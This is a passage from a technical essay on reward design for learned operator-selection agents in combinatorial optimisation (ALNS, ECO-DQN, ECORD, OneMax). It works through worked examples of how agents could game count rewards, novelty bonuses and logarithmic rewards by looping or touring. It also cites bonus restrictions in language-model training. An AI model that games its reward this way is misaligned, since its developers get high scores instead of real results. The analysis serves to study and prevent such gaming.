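| Only rejections | 0 | 0 |

The productive run now has a higher return than the loop, so an agent that can easily find new bests has no reason to loop. When improvements become rare, however, looping can give the higher return. Suppose an agent that searches instead of looping finds a new best with probability p at each step and earns nothing otherwise. Its discounted return is 10p, which is less than the loop's 3.3 whenever p is below one third. Searching also earns some points for accepted and improving steps, so the real threshold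 is lower. Even so, new bests will come far less often than one step in three for most of a 10,000-step search.

DRLH's agent has the information and operators it needs to learn the loop. Its state includes whether the last step improved the solution, and its operators include some that scatter customers at random and some that carefully put them back. To complete the loop, it only needs to reach a solution better than the one it has just made worse, not the exact solution it started from. It could do this by disturbing the solution after an improvement and repairing it after a setback. A good search behaves in roughly the same way and differs only in that it keeps finding new best solutions, so the loop is hard to recognise from the choice of operators alone.

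### How far the acceptance rule limits the loop

The agent earns nothing when the acceptance rule rejects a rise. If the rule accepts the rise with probability q, the agent needs an average of 1/q attempts to make the rise and one step to come back down, so it earns an average of 4q/(1 + q) points per step from the loop. For the van's rise from 21 to 23 km, this is about 1.1 points per step at a temperature of 2 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.5.

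In DRLH, the solver accepts every solution for the first 100 steps and measures how much the worse ones raise the cost. It then sets the starting temperature so that the acceptance rule accepts an average-sized rise 80% of the time. At that temperature, the loop still earns about 1.8 points per step for average-sized rises, and it earns less as the search cools.

But the points don't depend on the size of the rise. If the agent can find a rise much smaller than the temperature, that rise is almost always accepted, and the agent keeps earning nearly 2 points a step. On the van's instance, the smallest rise available from the 21 km tour is 2 km, so cooling soon stops the loop. In a problem with many solutions of almost equal cost, cooling stops it only near the end of the run. Cooling never stops the agent from collecting points for unchanged solutions.

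Some newer designs remove even this limit by letting the agent choose the temperature. *Island-DR-ALNS*, by Żychowski, Yao and Mańdziuk, trains several agents that search in parallel and exchange solutions. An agent earns 1 point for improving on the current solution, 5 for a new best in its own group of solutions and 10 for a new best across all groups, plus a term for behaving differently from the other agents. Ignoring that term, the loop earns half a point per step, the same as finding a new overall best once every 20 steps. Because the agent picks the temperature at every step, it can keep the acceptance rule permissive until the search ends.

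A small penalty for failure does little to stop an agent from collecting reward by repeatedly worsening a solution and restoring it. In *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2026) reward the choice of repair operator with 20 for a new best, 10 for any other improvement and −0.1 otherwise, plus a bonus for operators that the agent has used less often. Ignoring the bonus, a step that worsens the solution and a step that reverses it earn 9.9 points together. With their discount factor of 0.9, repeating these two steps forever is worth about 47, compared with 200 for endless new bests and −1 for endless failures.

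Their agents nevertheless did slightly better than ALNS. On 54 routing instances with time windows, they won 34 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 6, although they took roughly twice as long to run. On 54 instances without time windows, the difference was not statistically significant. A reward that agents can increase by looping is therefore not enough to ruin a solver, at least in runs of a few thousand steps, like theirs.

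### Kallestad's comparison of three rewards

Kallestad also trained agents on two alternatives to the 5-3-1-0 points. One gives 1 for any improvement on the current solution and −1 for everything else. Worsening a solution and then reversing the change therefore totals zero, while every rejected change scores −1. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that can no longer find a better solution loses 1,000 points if it keeps proposing changes that the acceptance rule rejects, but none if it keeps worsening the solution and reversing the change. It earns a positive total if it makes the solution much worse in one step and then improves it in several small ones.

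Kallestad compared the plus-or-minus reward with the 5-3-1-0 points on pickup-and-delivery problems with 100 locations and no time windows. After 1,000 steps, the median cost was 14.56 with the plus-or-minus reward and 14.22 with the points. After 10,000 steps, it was 13.71 with the plus-or-minus reward and 13.64 with the points. Kallestad notes that the plus-or-minus reward pushes the agent towards operators that improve the solution immediately.

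The other alternative is based on the cost:

reward = (best cost so far − cost of the new solution) ÷ best cost so far

This is the reward that did better than the points in runs of 1,000 steps and worse in runs of 10,000. The table gives the average gaps on pickup and delivery with time windows, with those for choosing operators uniformly at random as a baseline:

| Requests | 1,000 steps: points | 1,000 steps: cost-based | 1,000 steps: random | 10,000 steps: points | 10,000 steps: cost-based | 10,000 steps: random |
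|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.18% | 0.11% | 0.40% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| 35 | 5.78% | 3.65% | 6.40% | 2.02% | 2.32% | 2.77% |
| 80 | 4.85% | 4.39% | 7.23% | 2.95% | 3.87% | 3.36% |
| 130 | 4.66% | 4.33% | 6.71% | 2.84% | 3.04% | 3.37% |
| 300 | 3.15% | 3.00% | 6.51% | 0.64% | 1.88% | 2.18% |

Each row uses only five test instances, so the smallest differences mean little. The optimal cost for 300 requests was unknown, and Kallestad measured those gaps against the best solutions DRLH itself had found in 10,000 steps.

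If random choice is the reference policy, the points did not lead to reward hacking in these tests, since the agents trained on them never had a larger average gap than random choice. The agents also rarely idled in the most obvious way. One of the operators is deterministic, so using it again straight after it has failed wastes a step. In the tests with time windows, at most 0.25% of DRLH's uses of this operator were wasted, compared with 18–38% for ALNS. The agents may still have looped late in the run, but not enough to cancel the benefit of training.

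The cost-based agents were worse than random choice at two sizes in the long runs. This fits Kallestad's explanation that the feedback was late and noisy and the agents had too little training. He ran everything on one desktop computer, and the cost-based agents took much longer to train. He used the same settings, including the discount factor of 0.5, for all experiments.

The formula itself may also have contributed to the poor result. Unlike the best-so-far reward, it penalises the agent whenever a new solution is worse than the best found so far. Going from the 21 km tour to 23 km and then to the 19 km optimum earns −2/21 and then +2/21. With a discount factor of 0.5, this detour has a negative return, while staying at 21 km earns zero. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid the temporarily worse solutions that a long search needs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how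 well the best-so-far reward would work.

Kallestad encouraged further work on the cost-based reward. *Hyperheuristic Frameworks for Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later master's thesis, replaces the points with a reward based on percentage improvement. It cites reward hacking as a reason to design rewards carefully.

### Rewards for falls but not for rises

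A one-sided reward reflects the size of each fall in cost but ignores rises. *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one to train an agent that picks among four operators for changing a day's work schedule. The reward is the fall in cost divided by the best cost so far, or zero if the cost does not fall.

Under simulated annealing, the back-and-forth agent can collect such a reward repeatedly. At a temperature of 2, the rule accepts the rise from 21 to 23 km 37% of the time, so one round takes about 3.7 steps and earns 2 km (ignoring the division by the best cost). In 1,000 steps the agent collects about 540 km of improvement, although the starting tour can be shortened by at most 6 km.

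Cooling works better against this loop than against the one for points. A rise of d followed by a return earns d and takes 1 + exp(d/T) steps on average, where T is the temperature. Smaller rises are accepted more often but earn less when the agent reverses them. The agent earns the most per step, about 0.28T, from rises of about 1.28T. This maximum shrinks in proportion to the temperature, whereas a count reward gives full points for even the smallest fall.

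Zheng and colleagues avoid most of the problem by replacing a schedule only if the search finds a better one, so the agent can't make a schedule worse itself. A separate mutation step can still make schedules worse, and the agent may earn rewards for repairing that damage, but it can't control how much damage there is.

### A solver that accepts only improvements

*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues, 2026) tests several rewards in a solver where the agent picks an operator at each step, and the solver applies it only if it lowers the cost. An operator that fails is unavailable until another one succeeds. When all of them have failed, the solution is a local optimum, so the agent's run ends and the solver restarts from a random solution.

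Because the cost can only go down between restarts, the agent can't earn reward twice for the same decrease. With the improvement reward, the return is therefore exactly the drop in cost from the random start to the local optimum.

That was one of the three rewards they tested. They worried, however, that it would be hard to learn from. Their solver adds large penalties to the cost of incomplete or invalid solutions, so removing a violation can earn thousands of times more than shortening a valid tour, and a neural network tends to estimate either the large values or the small ones well, but not both. Their second reward compresses the range by taking a logarithm:

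reward = max(0, log₁₀(fall in cost))

Molinghen and colleagues point out the drawback themselves. Three falls of 10 earn 3 points and one fall of 100 earns 2, although the cost drops by 30 in one case and by 100 in the other. Accepting only improvements doesn't prevent this, because the acceptance rule limits the total fall but not the number of steps into which the agent divides it. The bias even depends on the unit of measurement. The following table gives the undiscounted return for a total fall of 100 km:

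| How the agent divides the fall | Return, cost in kilometres | Return, cost in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 100 km | 2 | 5 |
| 10 steps of 10 km | 10 | 40 |
| 50 steps of 2 km | 15 | 165 |
| 100 steps of 1 km | 0 | 300 |

Changing the unit from kilometres to metres adds 3 points to the logarithmic reward for every step that lowers the cost by at least 1 km. The larger the numbers used to express the cost, the closer the reward comes to a fixed number of points per improvement. When the cost is in kilometres, the agent earns nothing for reductions of 1 km or less.

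The third reward is a weighted sum of three terms: a fixed amount for any improvement, the computing time of the step, and the decrease in objective value per second. The first term is a count reward. A tuning program set the weights.

Molinghen and colleagues used these rewards to train two kinds of agent. The simpler kind, called a bandit, keeps a running average of the reward from each operator and ignores the current solution. One of their bandits, ε-greedy, usually picks the operator with the highest average and sometimes picks one at random. The other, upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for operators it has rarely tried. The second kind, deep agents, use neural networks that take the current solution into account. One is a double deep Q-network, which estimates the return from choosing each operator, and the other uses proximal policy optimisation, the policy gradient method that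 Kallestad used. All the agents learned from scratch on each instance, during the search.

As the researchers note, the preference for many small reductions in cost doesn't apply to bandits in the same way, because bandits use only the immediate reward. The logarithm can still make them rank operators wrongly. Suppose one operator always lowers the cost by 10, and another lowers it by 1,000 a quarter of the time and otherwise fails. Their average logarithmic rewards are 1 and 0.75, so the bandit ranks the first operator higher, although the second lowers the cost by 250 on average.

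The three test problems were the travelling salesman problem (80 instances), pickup and delivery with time windows (206), and car sequencing (82), which involves ordering cars on an assembly line so that no workstation gets too many demanding ones in a row. The researchers set aside half the instances of each problem for tuning. They compared the agents with three simple rules: choosing operators at random, using them in rotation, and always picking the one with the best average improvement per second so far. Each method ran ten times per instance, for 15 minutes on the two routing problems and 90 minutes on car sequencing.

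No method did best on every problem. On pickup and delivery, the simple rule based on improvement per second did best, with costs about 18% above the best known, closely followed by proximal policy optimisation and ε-greedy. On the travelling salesman problem, ε-greedy did best, first with the logarithmic reward and then with the time-based one. On car sequencing, proximal policy optimisation with the improvement reward did best, but it took an hour to overtake random choice. The deep agents were at a disadvantage because running and training a neural network left time for fewer search steps.

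The bandits did at least as well with the logarithmic reward as with the time-based one on both routing problems. Proximal policy optimisation gave similar results with either. The double deep Q-network was more sensitive to the choice of reward. On pickup and delivery, it did about as well as most other methods with the time-based reward, but with the logarithmic reward it got stuck at costs roughly 50% above the best known.

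That last result could be a sign of the bias towards small falls, but we can't tell, because the researchers didn't report whether the agent's return kept rising while it was stuck. They also reported results with the improvement reward only for car sequencing and with the other two only for routing, so the three rewards can't be compared on the same problem. They tried the double deep Q-network with the improvement reward on the routing problems, but left it out because the tuning program set it to choose almost entirely at random. In that case the aligned reward seems to have been too hard to learn from, which is the problem the logarithm was supposed to fix.

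The agents also had few ways to exploit the logarithm, because they chose among only a handful of operators and a fixed rule determined which change each operator made. An agent that directly controlled the size of its changes would have more ways to do so.

### Points only for a new best

In *Online Control of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reijnen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use an agent that chooses a destroy operator, a repair operator, how much of the solution to destroy (from 10% to 100%) and the temperature at each step. The agent receives a reward of 5 for a new best solution and 0 otherwise.

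Dropping the lower scores stops the agent from earning the same points twice, even though it sets the temperature. Returning to an earlier solution never beats the record, so it earns nothing. On the van's instance, the detour run now earns 15 points and the back-and-forth run 10, which ranks them correctly.

The reward still doesn't depend on the size of each improvement. Removing customers 2 and 4 from the 25 km starting tour and reinserting them in the right places gives the 19 km optimum in a single step, for 5 points. A run that goes from 25 to 23 to 21 km and stops there earns 10 points. An agent could therefore earn more by destroying only a small part of the solution at each step and making many small improvements, even if larger changes would lead to a better solution.

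Reijnen and colleagues' results show no sign of this. Their main test was an orienteering problem, in which a traveller has limited time to collect prizes from customers and travel times are random. On instances with 100 customers, their agent collected prizes worth 11.75 on average, against 11.26 for ALNS with standard settings and 11.36 for ALNS with tuned ones. On vehicle routing with 100 customers, the agent's average distance after 1,000 steps was 16.80, against 17.84 for standard ALNS.

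On orienteering instances with 50 customers, a version of the agent trained to choose only the operators collected 8.28 on average. Letting it also choose how much of the solution to destroy raised this to 8.31, and adding the temperature raised it to 8.44. If the agent had been making small changes to earn extra reward at the expense of solution quality, control over the amount of destruction should have lowered the result.

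Reijnen and colleagues also plot the average reward per run during training. It rises quickly and then levels off, and it is higher for larger instances, which they attribute to the greater variety of routes. The rise means the agent learned to break its record more often per run, but more records don't necessarily mean a better final one. They don't plot the prizes collected over the same training period.

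Plotting the return and the solution cost over training would show directly whether a count reward leads to hacking. Kallestad and Molinghen and their colleagues plot the cost within a search, not over training. No known published training curve for a count reward shows the return rising while the solutions get worse, so the case against these rewards rests on calculation rather than on an observed failure.

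## Rewards for reaching new solutions

The back-and-forth loop works because the agent can earn points for the same solutions repeatedly. An obvious remedy is a novelty bonus, a reward for reaching a solution that the agent has not yet visited in the run. Designers also use novelty bonuses to encourage the agent to leave local optima.

### The price of leaving a local optimum

A search can leave a local optimum only by accepting a step that brings no improvement. The van's search can get from 1-4-2-3 to the optimum through the 23 km tour or through 4-1-2-3, which is 21 km long, the same as 1-4-2-3. On harder instances, every way out may lead through worse solutions, often several in a row.

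The improvement reward penalises the agent as soon as it moves to a worse solution, and the agent recovers the loss only if it later finds a better one. An untrained agent usually doesn't. Suppose it goes from the 21 km tour to the 23 km tour and then swaps two customers at random. The six possible swaps give tours of 19, 21, 21, 25, 27 and 27 km, which average 23.3 km. If the solver accepts every swap, the two steps together earn −2.3 on average, so the agent learns to stay where it is.

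The best-so-far reward does not penalise the agent for the rise, but the two steps earn a reward only one time in six. On a large instance, the chance would be much smaller. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for the rise itself, before it has learned what to do next.

### The original ALNS scores

Novelty already mattered in the scores from which the count rewards descend. Ropke and Pisinger (2006), in *An Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search Heuristic for the Pickup and Delivery Problem*, gave an operator points for three kinds of result. Their tuned values were:

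| Result of the step | Points |
|---|---|
| A new best solution | 33 |
| A better solution than the current one, not accepted before | 9 |
| A worse solution than the current one, accepted for the first time | 13 |

A worse but new solution therefore scored more than an ordinary improvement. Ropke and Pisinger wanted to favour operators that take the search to unexplored solutions. If one operator always produced new, worse solutions that the solver accepted, and another always produced ordinary improvements, the solver would end up choosing the first operator 59% of the time. This does little damage in ALNS, which can't choose when to disturb the search. Later versions of ALNS usually score the ordinary improvement higher, as Kallestad's 5-3-1-0 reward does.

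An agent rewarded with these scores could no longer profit from the simplest loop, moving back and forth. In the six-step van example, the back-and-forth run earns 66 points for its two new best solutions and nothing afterwards, while the detour run earns 112.

But the rule only stops the agent from returning to exactly the same solution. With twenty customers, there are so many tours that an agent can wander for the whole run without repeating one. If it alternates between worse and better solutions, all of them new, it earns 11,000 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 6,600 for a run with 200 new bests followed by 800 rejections. The wandering agent would earn the most by making many small rises and then one large fall, because each rise earns more than a fall.

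### ECO-DQN's bonus for local optima

Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, used a more selective bonus. Their agent, ECO-DQN, works on the maximum cut problem (Max-Cut), which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The cut value is the number of these edges, or their total weight if they are weighted. Because f is minimised, it is defined here as minus the cut value.

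At each step the agent flips one vertex, moving it to the other group. It can reverse any decision by flipping the same vertex again later. The solver has no acceptance rule, so it carries out every flip the agent chooses. A run starts from a random division and lasts 2|V| steps, where |V| is the number of vertices. The user keeps the best division found at any step.

The agent can earn two rewards at each step:

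- a record reward, equal to the increase in the best cut value so far, divided by |V|
- a bonus of 1/|V| for reaching a local optimum that it has not visited before in the run.

The record reward is the best-so-far reward, scaled by the size of the instance. Barrett and colleagues added the bonus for reaching new local optima because records become rare after the early part of a run. They chose local optima because the best cut is one of them and because good local optima tend to lie close together. The agent is supposed to learn to move from one to the next.

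The state includes the difference between the current cut and the record, as the best-so-far reward requires. The bonus is harder to predict because it depends on every solution visited so far. The agent has only indirect evidence, such as how many steps ago each vertex last moved and how many flips would raise the cut, so it can't always tell whether a local optimum is new.

### A ring of twenty vertices

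On an unweighted graph, the agent earns the same reward for reaching a new local optimum as for adding one edge to the cut. In a ring of 20 vertices, each joined to its two neighbours, the best cut puts every pair of neighbours in different groups and so cuts all 20 edges.

Suppose the run starts with two flaws (edges between vertices of the same group) on opposite sides of the ring. The cut value is 18. Every vertex has at least one of its two edges cut, so no flip raises the cut value, and the division is a local optimum. If the agent flips a vertex at the end of a flaw, the flaw moves to that vertex's other edge. The cut value stays at 18, and the agent has reached a new local optimum. There are 340 such local optima, because there are 170 ways to place two flaws that don't share a vertex, and the two groups can be swapped in each.

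The run lasts 40 steps. A direct agent moves one flaw towards the other. Each of its first eight flips reaches a new local optimum, the ninth brings the flaws side by side, and the tenth removes both. The agent then flips one vertex back and forth until the run ends. A touring agent keeps moving the flaws around without letting them meet.

| | Direct agent | Touring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut edges gained | 2 | 0 |
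| New local optima | 9 | 40 |
| Return, undiscounted | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| Return with γ = 0.95, as in ECO-DQN | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Best cut value | 20 | 18 |

The touring agent has a much higher return but never finds the best cut. The 40-step horizon allows up to 40 new local optima, one per step. If Barrett and colleagues had counted only strict local optima, meaning solutions that any single flip makes worse, the limit would be 20, because no two strict local optima are a single flip apart. Twenty bonuses would still earn as much reward as cutting every edge in the ring.

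An ideal agent would do both. It would get the highest possible return, 2.05, by touring for 38 steps and using the last two to remove the flaws. The user would then receive the best cut, but as late as possible.

On other graphs, even the run with the highest return can miss the best cut. Suppose the agent can gain one more edge only by flipping a whole cluster of six vertices, with no local optimum on the way. (An example is a cluster in which three vertices are each connected to all of the other three.) The six flips earn 1/|V| for the edge and 1/|V| for the new local optimum, or 2/|V| in total. Six flips in another part of the graph can earn up to 6/|V| if they reach enough unvisited local optima.

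Barrett and colleagues trained their agents on less regular graphs, but these also leave room for touring. Their random graphs connect each pair of vertices with probability 0.15 and give each edge a weight of +1 or −1. With 20 vertices, such a graph has about 28 edges, roughly 14 of them positive, so the best cut value averages at most about 14. The bonuses can be worth as much as 40 edges in total. On average, nearly one vertex per graph has no edges. Flipping such a vertex leaves the cut unchanged but produces a new solution, so the agent can collect a second bonus for every local optimum it finds.

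### What ECO-DQN's agents did

Barrett and colleagues trained agents with and without the bonus and compared them on the true objective, the cuts they found. On random graphs with 40 vertices, the bonus made training faster and more stable and slightly improved the final cuts. They then tested the same agents on graphs of up to 500 vertices, with 50 runs per graph. Both versions were nearly optimal on small graphs, but the agents trained with the bonus did noticeably better on larger ones. Barrett and colleagues plot these differences but don't give figures for them.

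The other changes mattered more. Removing either the reversible flips or the extra observations made the agent do worse than S2V-DQN, an earlier agent that moves vertices into one group and cannot move them back.

The agents' behaviour during training is also evidence against reward hacking. On graphs with 200 vertices, half-trained agents often returned to solutions they had already seen, while fully trained agents found more local optima and better cuts, so the bonus and the true objective rose together. Doubling the run from 400 to 800 steps raised the average result from 98% to 99% of the best known cut value, so at least some of the extra steps led to better cuts.

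The results for 20 vertices are harder to interpret. In a single run on random graphs of this size, ECO-DQN averaged 97% of the best cut value, no better than S2V-DQN, while at 40 vertices it averaged 100%. Touring could explain the 3% shortfall, but on such small graphs 3% is less than half an edge, so missing one edge on some of the graphs would also produce it. The published comparison of agents trained with and without the bonus covers only training on 40 vertices.

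### ECORD drops the bonus

Barrett, Parsonson and Laterre (2022) presented a successor, ECORD, in *Learning to Solve Combinatorial Graph Partitioning Problems via Efficient Exploration*. ECORD keeps the record reward and the reversible flips but has no bonus for local optima. It runs a graph neural network only once per instance, and then a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the run so far, chooses the flips. Each step takes much less computing because the solver doesn't have to process the whole graph again.

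The following table gives average cut values as a percentage of the best known value, for agents trained on graphs with 40 vertices and tested on graphs with 500. Hub graphs are Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few vertices have many edges.

| Training graphs | Test graphs | ECO-DQN | ECORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Random | Hub | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Hub | Random | 97.9% | 99.6% |
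| Hub | Hub | 99.0% | 96.7% |

ECORD did better on random graphs and ECO-DQN on hub graphs. An agent can therefore do very well without the bonus, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two agents also differ in their networks, training algorithms and discount factors (0.7 for ECORD). On a graph with 10,000 vertices, ECORD reached 97.2% in three minutes and ECO-DQN 89.8%, with much of the difference due to speed. A simple rule that usually picks the flip with the largest immediate gain reached 95.7%.

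ECORD still rewards exploration, but in the choice of flips rather than in the solutions reached. Its training method, Munchausen DQN, adds a bonus for unpredictable choices and cancels 90% of it with a second term that favours confident ones. With ECORD's settings, the net bonus per step is −0.001 × ln p, where p is the probability of the chosen flip. On the 500-vertex graphs used to train the full version, an agent that picks vertices uniformly at random would earn about 0.006 per step from this term, as much as it would for adding three edges to the cut. An agent choosing between two equally likely flips would earn about a third of the reward for one edge.

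This is another hackable proxy by the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, but its effect is easier to control because the designer can reduce the randomness after training. Barrett and colleagues did this for ECORD by choosing the temperature that gave the best cuts. Some randomness helped on large graphs, where an agent that always took the flip it rated highest could get stuck in a loop. A version trained to act deterministically reached only 93.3% on the 10,000-vertex graph. A designer can't remove a novelty bonus as easily, because the agent's estimates of the return already include it.

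A search can also explore without any reward for doing so. Tabu search, a classical method, takes the best available move but forbids reversing recent ones. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) found that tabu search, and a simple learned version of it called SoftTabu, often matched or beat ECO-DQN, with no significant difference on the graphs from the original ECO-DQN experiments. The paper attributes most of ECO-DQN's performance to the observations that let it imitate tabu search, such as the time since each vertex last moved. This fits the original ablation, in which removing those observations hurt performance more than removing the bonus.

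### The case for novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus can help an agent find lower-cost solutions even though its return doesn't match the fall in cost. The record reward's return matches exactly, but that doesn't help if an agent trained on it alone never learns to leave its first local optimum. The bonus gives the agent a reward to learn from when it goes many steps without a new record, and this improved the cuts in the ECO-DQN experiments.

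Restricting the bonus to local optima also makes it harder to exploit. If the agent earned a bonus for any new solution, nearly any sequence of flips would earn it, because the ring has about a million possible divisions and a run visits at most 41 of them. Some divisions cut few or no edges. At a local optimum of an unweighted graph, every vertex has at least half of its edges cut, since otherwise flipping it would raise the cut value. The division therefore cuts at least half of all edges. An agent that seeks new local optima can still miss the best cut, but to earn more bonuses it has to keep finding solutions of at least this quality.

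That floor is not very high, since the worst local optimum on the ring cuts 10 of the 20 edges. The equivalent restriction in routing would reward only new tours that no available operator can improve, but such tours have no similar guarantee in general.

How long the bonus lasts also matters. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has seen during training, from episodic bonuses, which start afresh in each run. A global bonus for a state fades as the state becomes familiar. ECO-DQN's bonus is episodic, so the agent can collect it for the same local optima in every run on the same graph, however long training lasts. The total bonus in a run reflects the number of local optima found, which has no value to the user in itself. More training therefore doesn't remove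 the conflict with the record reward.

### Recent evidence on diversity

In *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026) trained agents that work on a population of solutions at once. They tested the agents on Max-Cut and maximum independent set, which asks for the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. They penalised the agents for revisiting solutions and found that larger penalties reduced revisits without making the solutions worse, at least under the conditions used in training.

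This result is also relevant to novelty bonuses. In a run of fixed length, a penalty of c for each revisit gives the agent the same incentives as a bonus of c for each new solution, because the two returns differ only by a constant. The result suggests that designers can discourage revisits without reducing solution quality, even if they drop the restriction to local optima.

Garmendia and colleagues also trained a second network to create new solutions when members of the population stop improving. The network takes as input an exploration weight that balances the quality of new solutions against their difference from existing ones. Like ECORD's temperature, this weight lets the designer adjust exploration after training. The combined method was competitive with strong classical and learned solvers.

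*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) describes a routing solver trained with an extra term that encourages it to construct different starting solutions. For each of 10,000 instances, the researchers compared eight starting solutions from this solver with eight from an earlier solver trained without the term. The new solver's solutions were about 15% more diverse on all three measures. This suggests that the term can increase diversity, although the two solvers also differ in other ways, and more diverse starting solutions do not necessarily lead to lower-cost routes.

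Some designs reward new behaviour instead of new solutions. The large neighbourhood search by Yu and colleagues gives a bonus of δ(1 − u/m), where δ sets the size of the bonus, u is the number of times the agent has used the chosen repair operator, and m is the count for the most-used operator. A step that fails to improve the solution gets a penalty of 0.1 but still receives the bonus, so the agent earns a positive reward for failing with an unused operator whenever δ exceeds 0.1. The bonus shrinks as the agent uses the operator more, so the agent can't earn reward from one bad operator for long, but it can by rotating among several.

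The clearest evidence against simply adding a novelty bonus comes from training language models to solve mathematics problems. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that results got worse when the researchers added the bonus directly to the task reward. Keeping exploration separate from the optimisation of the task reward raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 45.6% to 48.9%, while training the ordinary model for four times as many steps gave 47.3%. The result may not carry over to routing or Max-Cut, because a search can benefit from a poor intermediate solution, whereas a mathematics answer is either right or wrong.

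Other researchers in that field do add a novelty bonus to the reward, but only for correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) uses this restriction so that the model is not rewarded for new wrong answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to 20% of the largest task reward. ECO-DQN's restriction to local optima has a similar purpose, but only the length of the run limits the total its agent can collect.

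*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) applies the idea to language models that write programs to solve optimisation problems. A model earns a bonus if its solution is correct and its strategy differs from those of other successful attempts. The researchers withhold the bonus when the declared strategy doesn't match the program, for instance when a model declares a heuristic search but its program calls an exact solver. Without that check, a model could earn the bonus by relabelling the same method.

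## Rewards with time charges, penalties or a stand-in for the cost

Count rewards and novelty bonuses reward steps that often accompany a fall in cost. Other designs add a term to the cost, such as a charge for computing time or a penalty for breaking a rule. Still others replace the cost with a related quantity that the solver can calculate sooner.

### Charges for time

A time charge subtracts an amount from the reward for each step or second of computing. If all runs have the same number of steps and every step carries the same charge, all returns fall equally and the best policy stays the same. If the agent can stop early, the charge may make it stop too soon. The van's search needs two steps to get from the 21 km tour to the 19 km optimum, so with a charge of more than 1 km per step, the agent earns more by stopping at 21 km. If some operators are slower than others, a charge such as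 the one in Molinghen and colleagues' time-based reward also steers the agent towards the faster ones.

A time charge is clearly appropriate when the user wants a short run. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, but their agents still got slower during training.

The OneMax problem is to find a hidden string of n zeros and ones. Each time the solver submits a guess, it learns how many positions are right, which counts as one evaluation. The true cost is the number of evaluations until the solver finds the string. The solver is a genetic algorithm that keeps one current guess. In each iteration it makes λ altered copies of the current guess, where λ is called the population size. It then picks the best copy and makes λ blends of that copy with the current guess. The best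 blend replaces the current guess if it is at least as good. A larger λ also makes the copies differ more from the current guess.

The agent sees how many positions are right and chooses λ from the powers of two up to n. A good λ grows as the guess improves. Theorists have derived the rule λ = √(n/(n − number of right positions)). For n = 100, this rule gives a λ of about 1.4 when half the positions are right and 10 when only one is wrong.

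The reward for an iteration is

reward = gain in right positions − evaluations used

In a run that finds the string, the gains add up to the number of positions that were wrong at the start, and the charges add up to the run time. The agent can't influence the start, so without discounting, a higher expected return always means a shorter expected run. (Nguyen and colleagues stopped very long training runs early and included the gain to tell those runs apart.)

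An iteration uses about 2λ evaluations, so with λ = 64 the agent immediately loses roughly 128 points, while the time saved appears only in later rewards. The smallest population always has the smallest immediate charge.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a double deep Q-network with a discount factor of 0.99, ten times for each size. At size 50, the best policies it found were about as fast as the theoretical rule. At size 300, they needed 2,500 evaluations on average, against 1,889 for the rule. In an example at size 100, the agent found a good policy early in training, but its run times then rose and stayed high while it chose λ = 1 almost everywhere. Over all ten runs at this size, only 5% of the tested policies came close to the rule's run time, and almost none from the last quarter of training did.

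### Reward shifting

Nguyen and colleagues blamed too little exploration. With the original reward, the agent's policy hardly changed from one test to the next. Raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% made little difference.

Their remedy was reward shifting, a method by Sun and colleagues that adds a constant to every reward. An untrained network's estimates of the return start near zero. Subtracting 3 from every reward moves the true returns further below zero, so an action looks worse once the agent has tried it, and the agent moves on to untried ones. Adding a positive constant has the opposite effect.

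The best constant depended on the problem size, so Nguyen and colleagues set it automatically. The agent first takes 10,000 random steps, and the constant is −0.2 times the absolute value of the median reward. An extended version of the study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2026), replaces this with a formula based on the mean and quartiles, which gives shifts from about −1 at size 50 to −10 at size 300. It also tests the original reward without discounting. The table gives the average number of evaluations for the best policies found:

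| | Size 50 | Size 100 | Size 200 | Size 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical rule, rounded to the available λ | 274 | 593 | 1,249 | 1,889 |
| Original reward, γ = 0.99 | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| Reward divided by n, γ = 0.99 | 255 | 584 | 1,364 | 2,078 |
| Best fixed shift, γ = 0.99 | 250 | 542 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Automatic shift (2025), γ = 0.99 | 250 | 542 | 1,179 | 1,830 |
| Original reward, γ = 1 | 247 | 550 | 1,173 | 1,809 |
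| Near-optimal policy | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

With no discounting, the original reward beats the theoretical rule at every size. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an agent with γ = 0.99 looks only about 100 steps ahead, while a run under the theoretical rule takes about 150 steps at size 100 and more at larger sizes.

The effect is easy to calculate for the last wrong position when n = 100. With λ = 1, an iteration takes one evaluation and succeeds with probability 0.006. With λ = 8, it takes about 13 evaluations and succeeds with probability 0.15. The larger population therefore needs about half as many evaluations on average, but with γ = 0.99 it has the lower return:

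| Last wrong position | λ = 1 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected evaluations | 171 | 87 |
| Return, γ = 1 | −170 | −86 |
| Return, γ = 0.995 | −92 | −83 |
| Return, γ = 0.99 | −63 | −81 |
| Return, γ = 0.99, shift of −3 | −253 | −100 |
| Return, γ = 0.99, shift of +3 | +127 | −62 |

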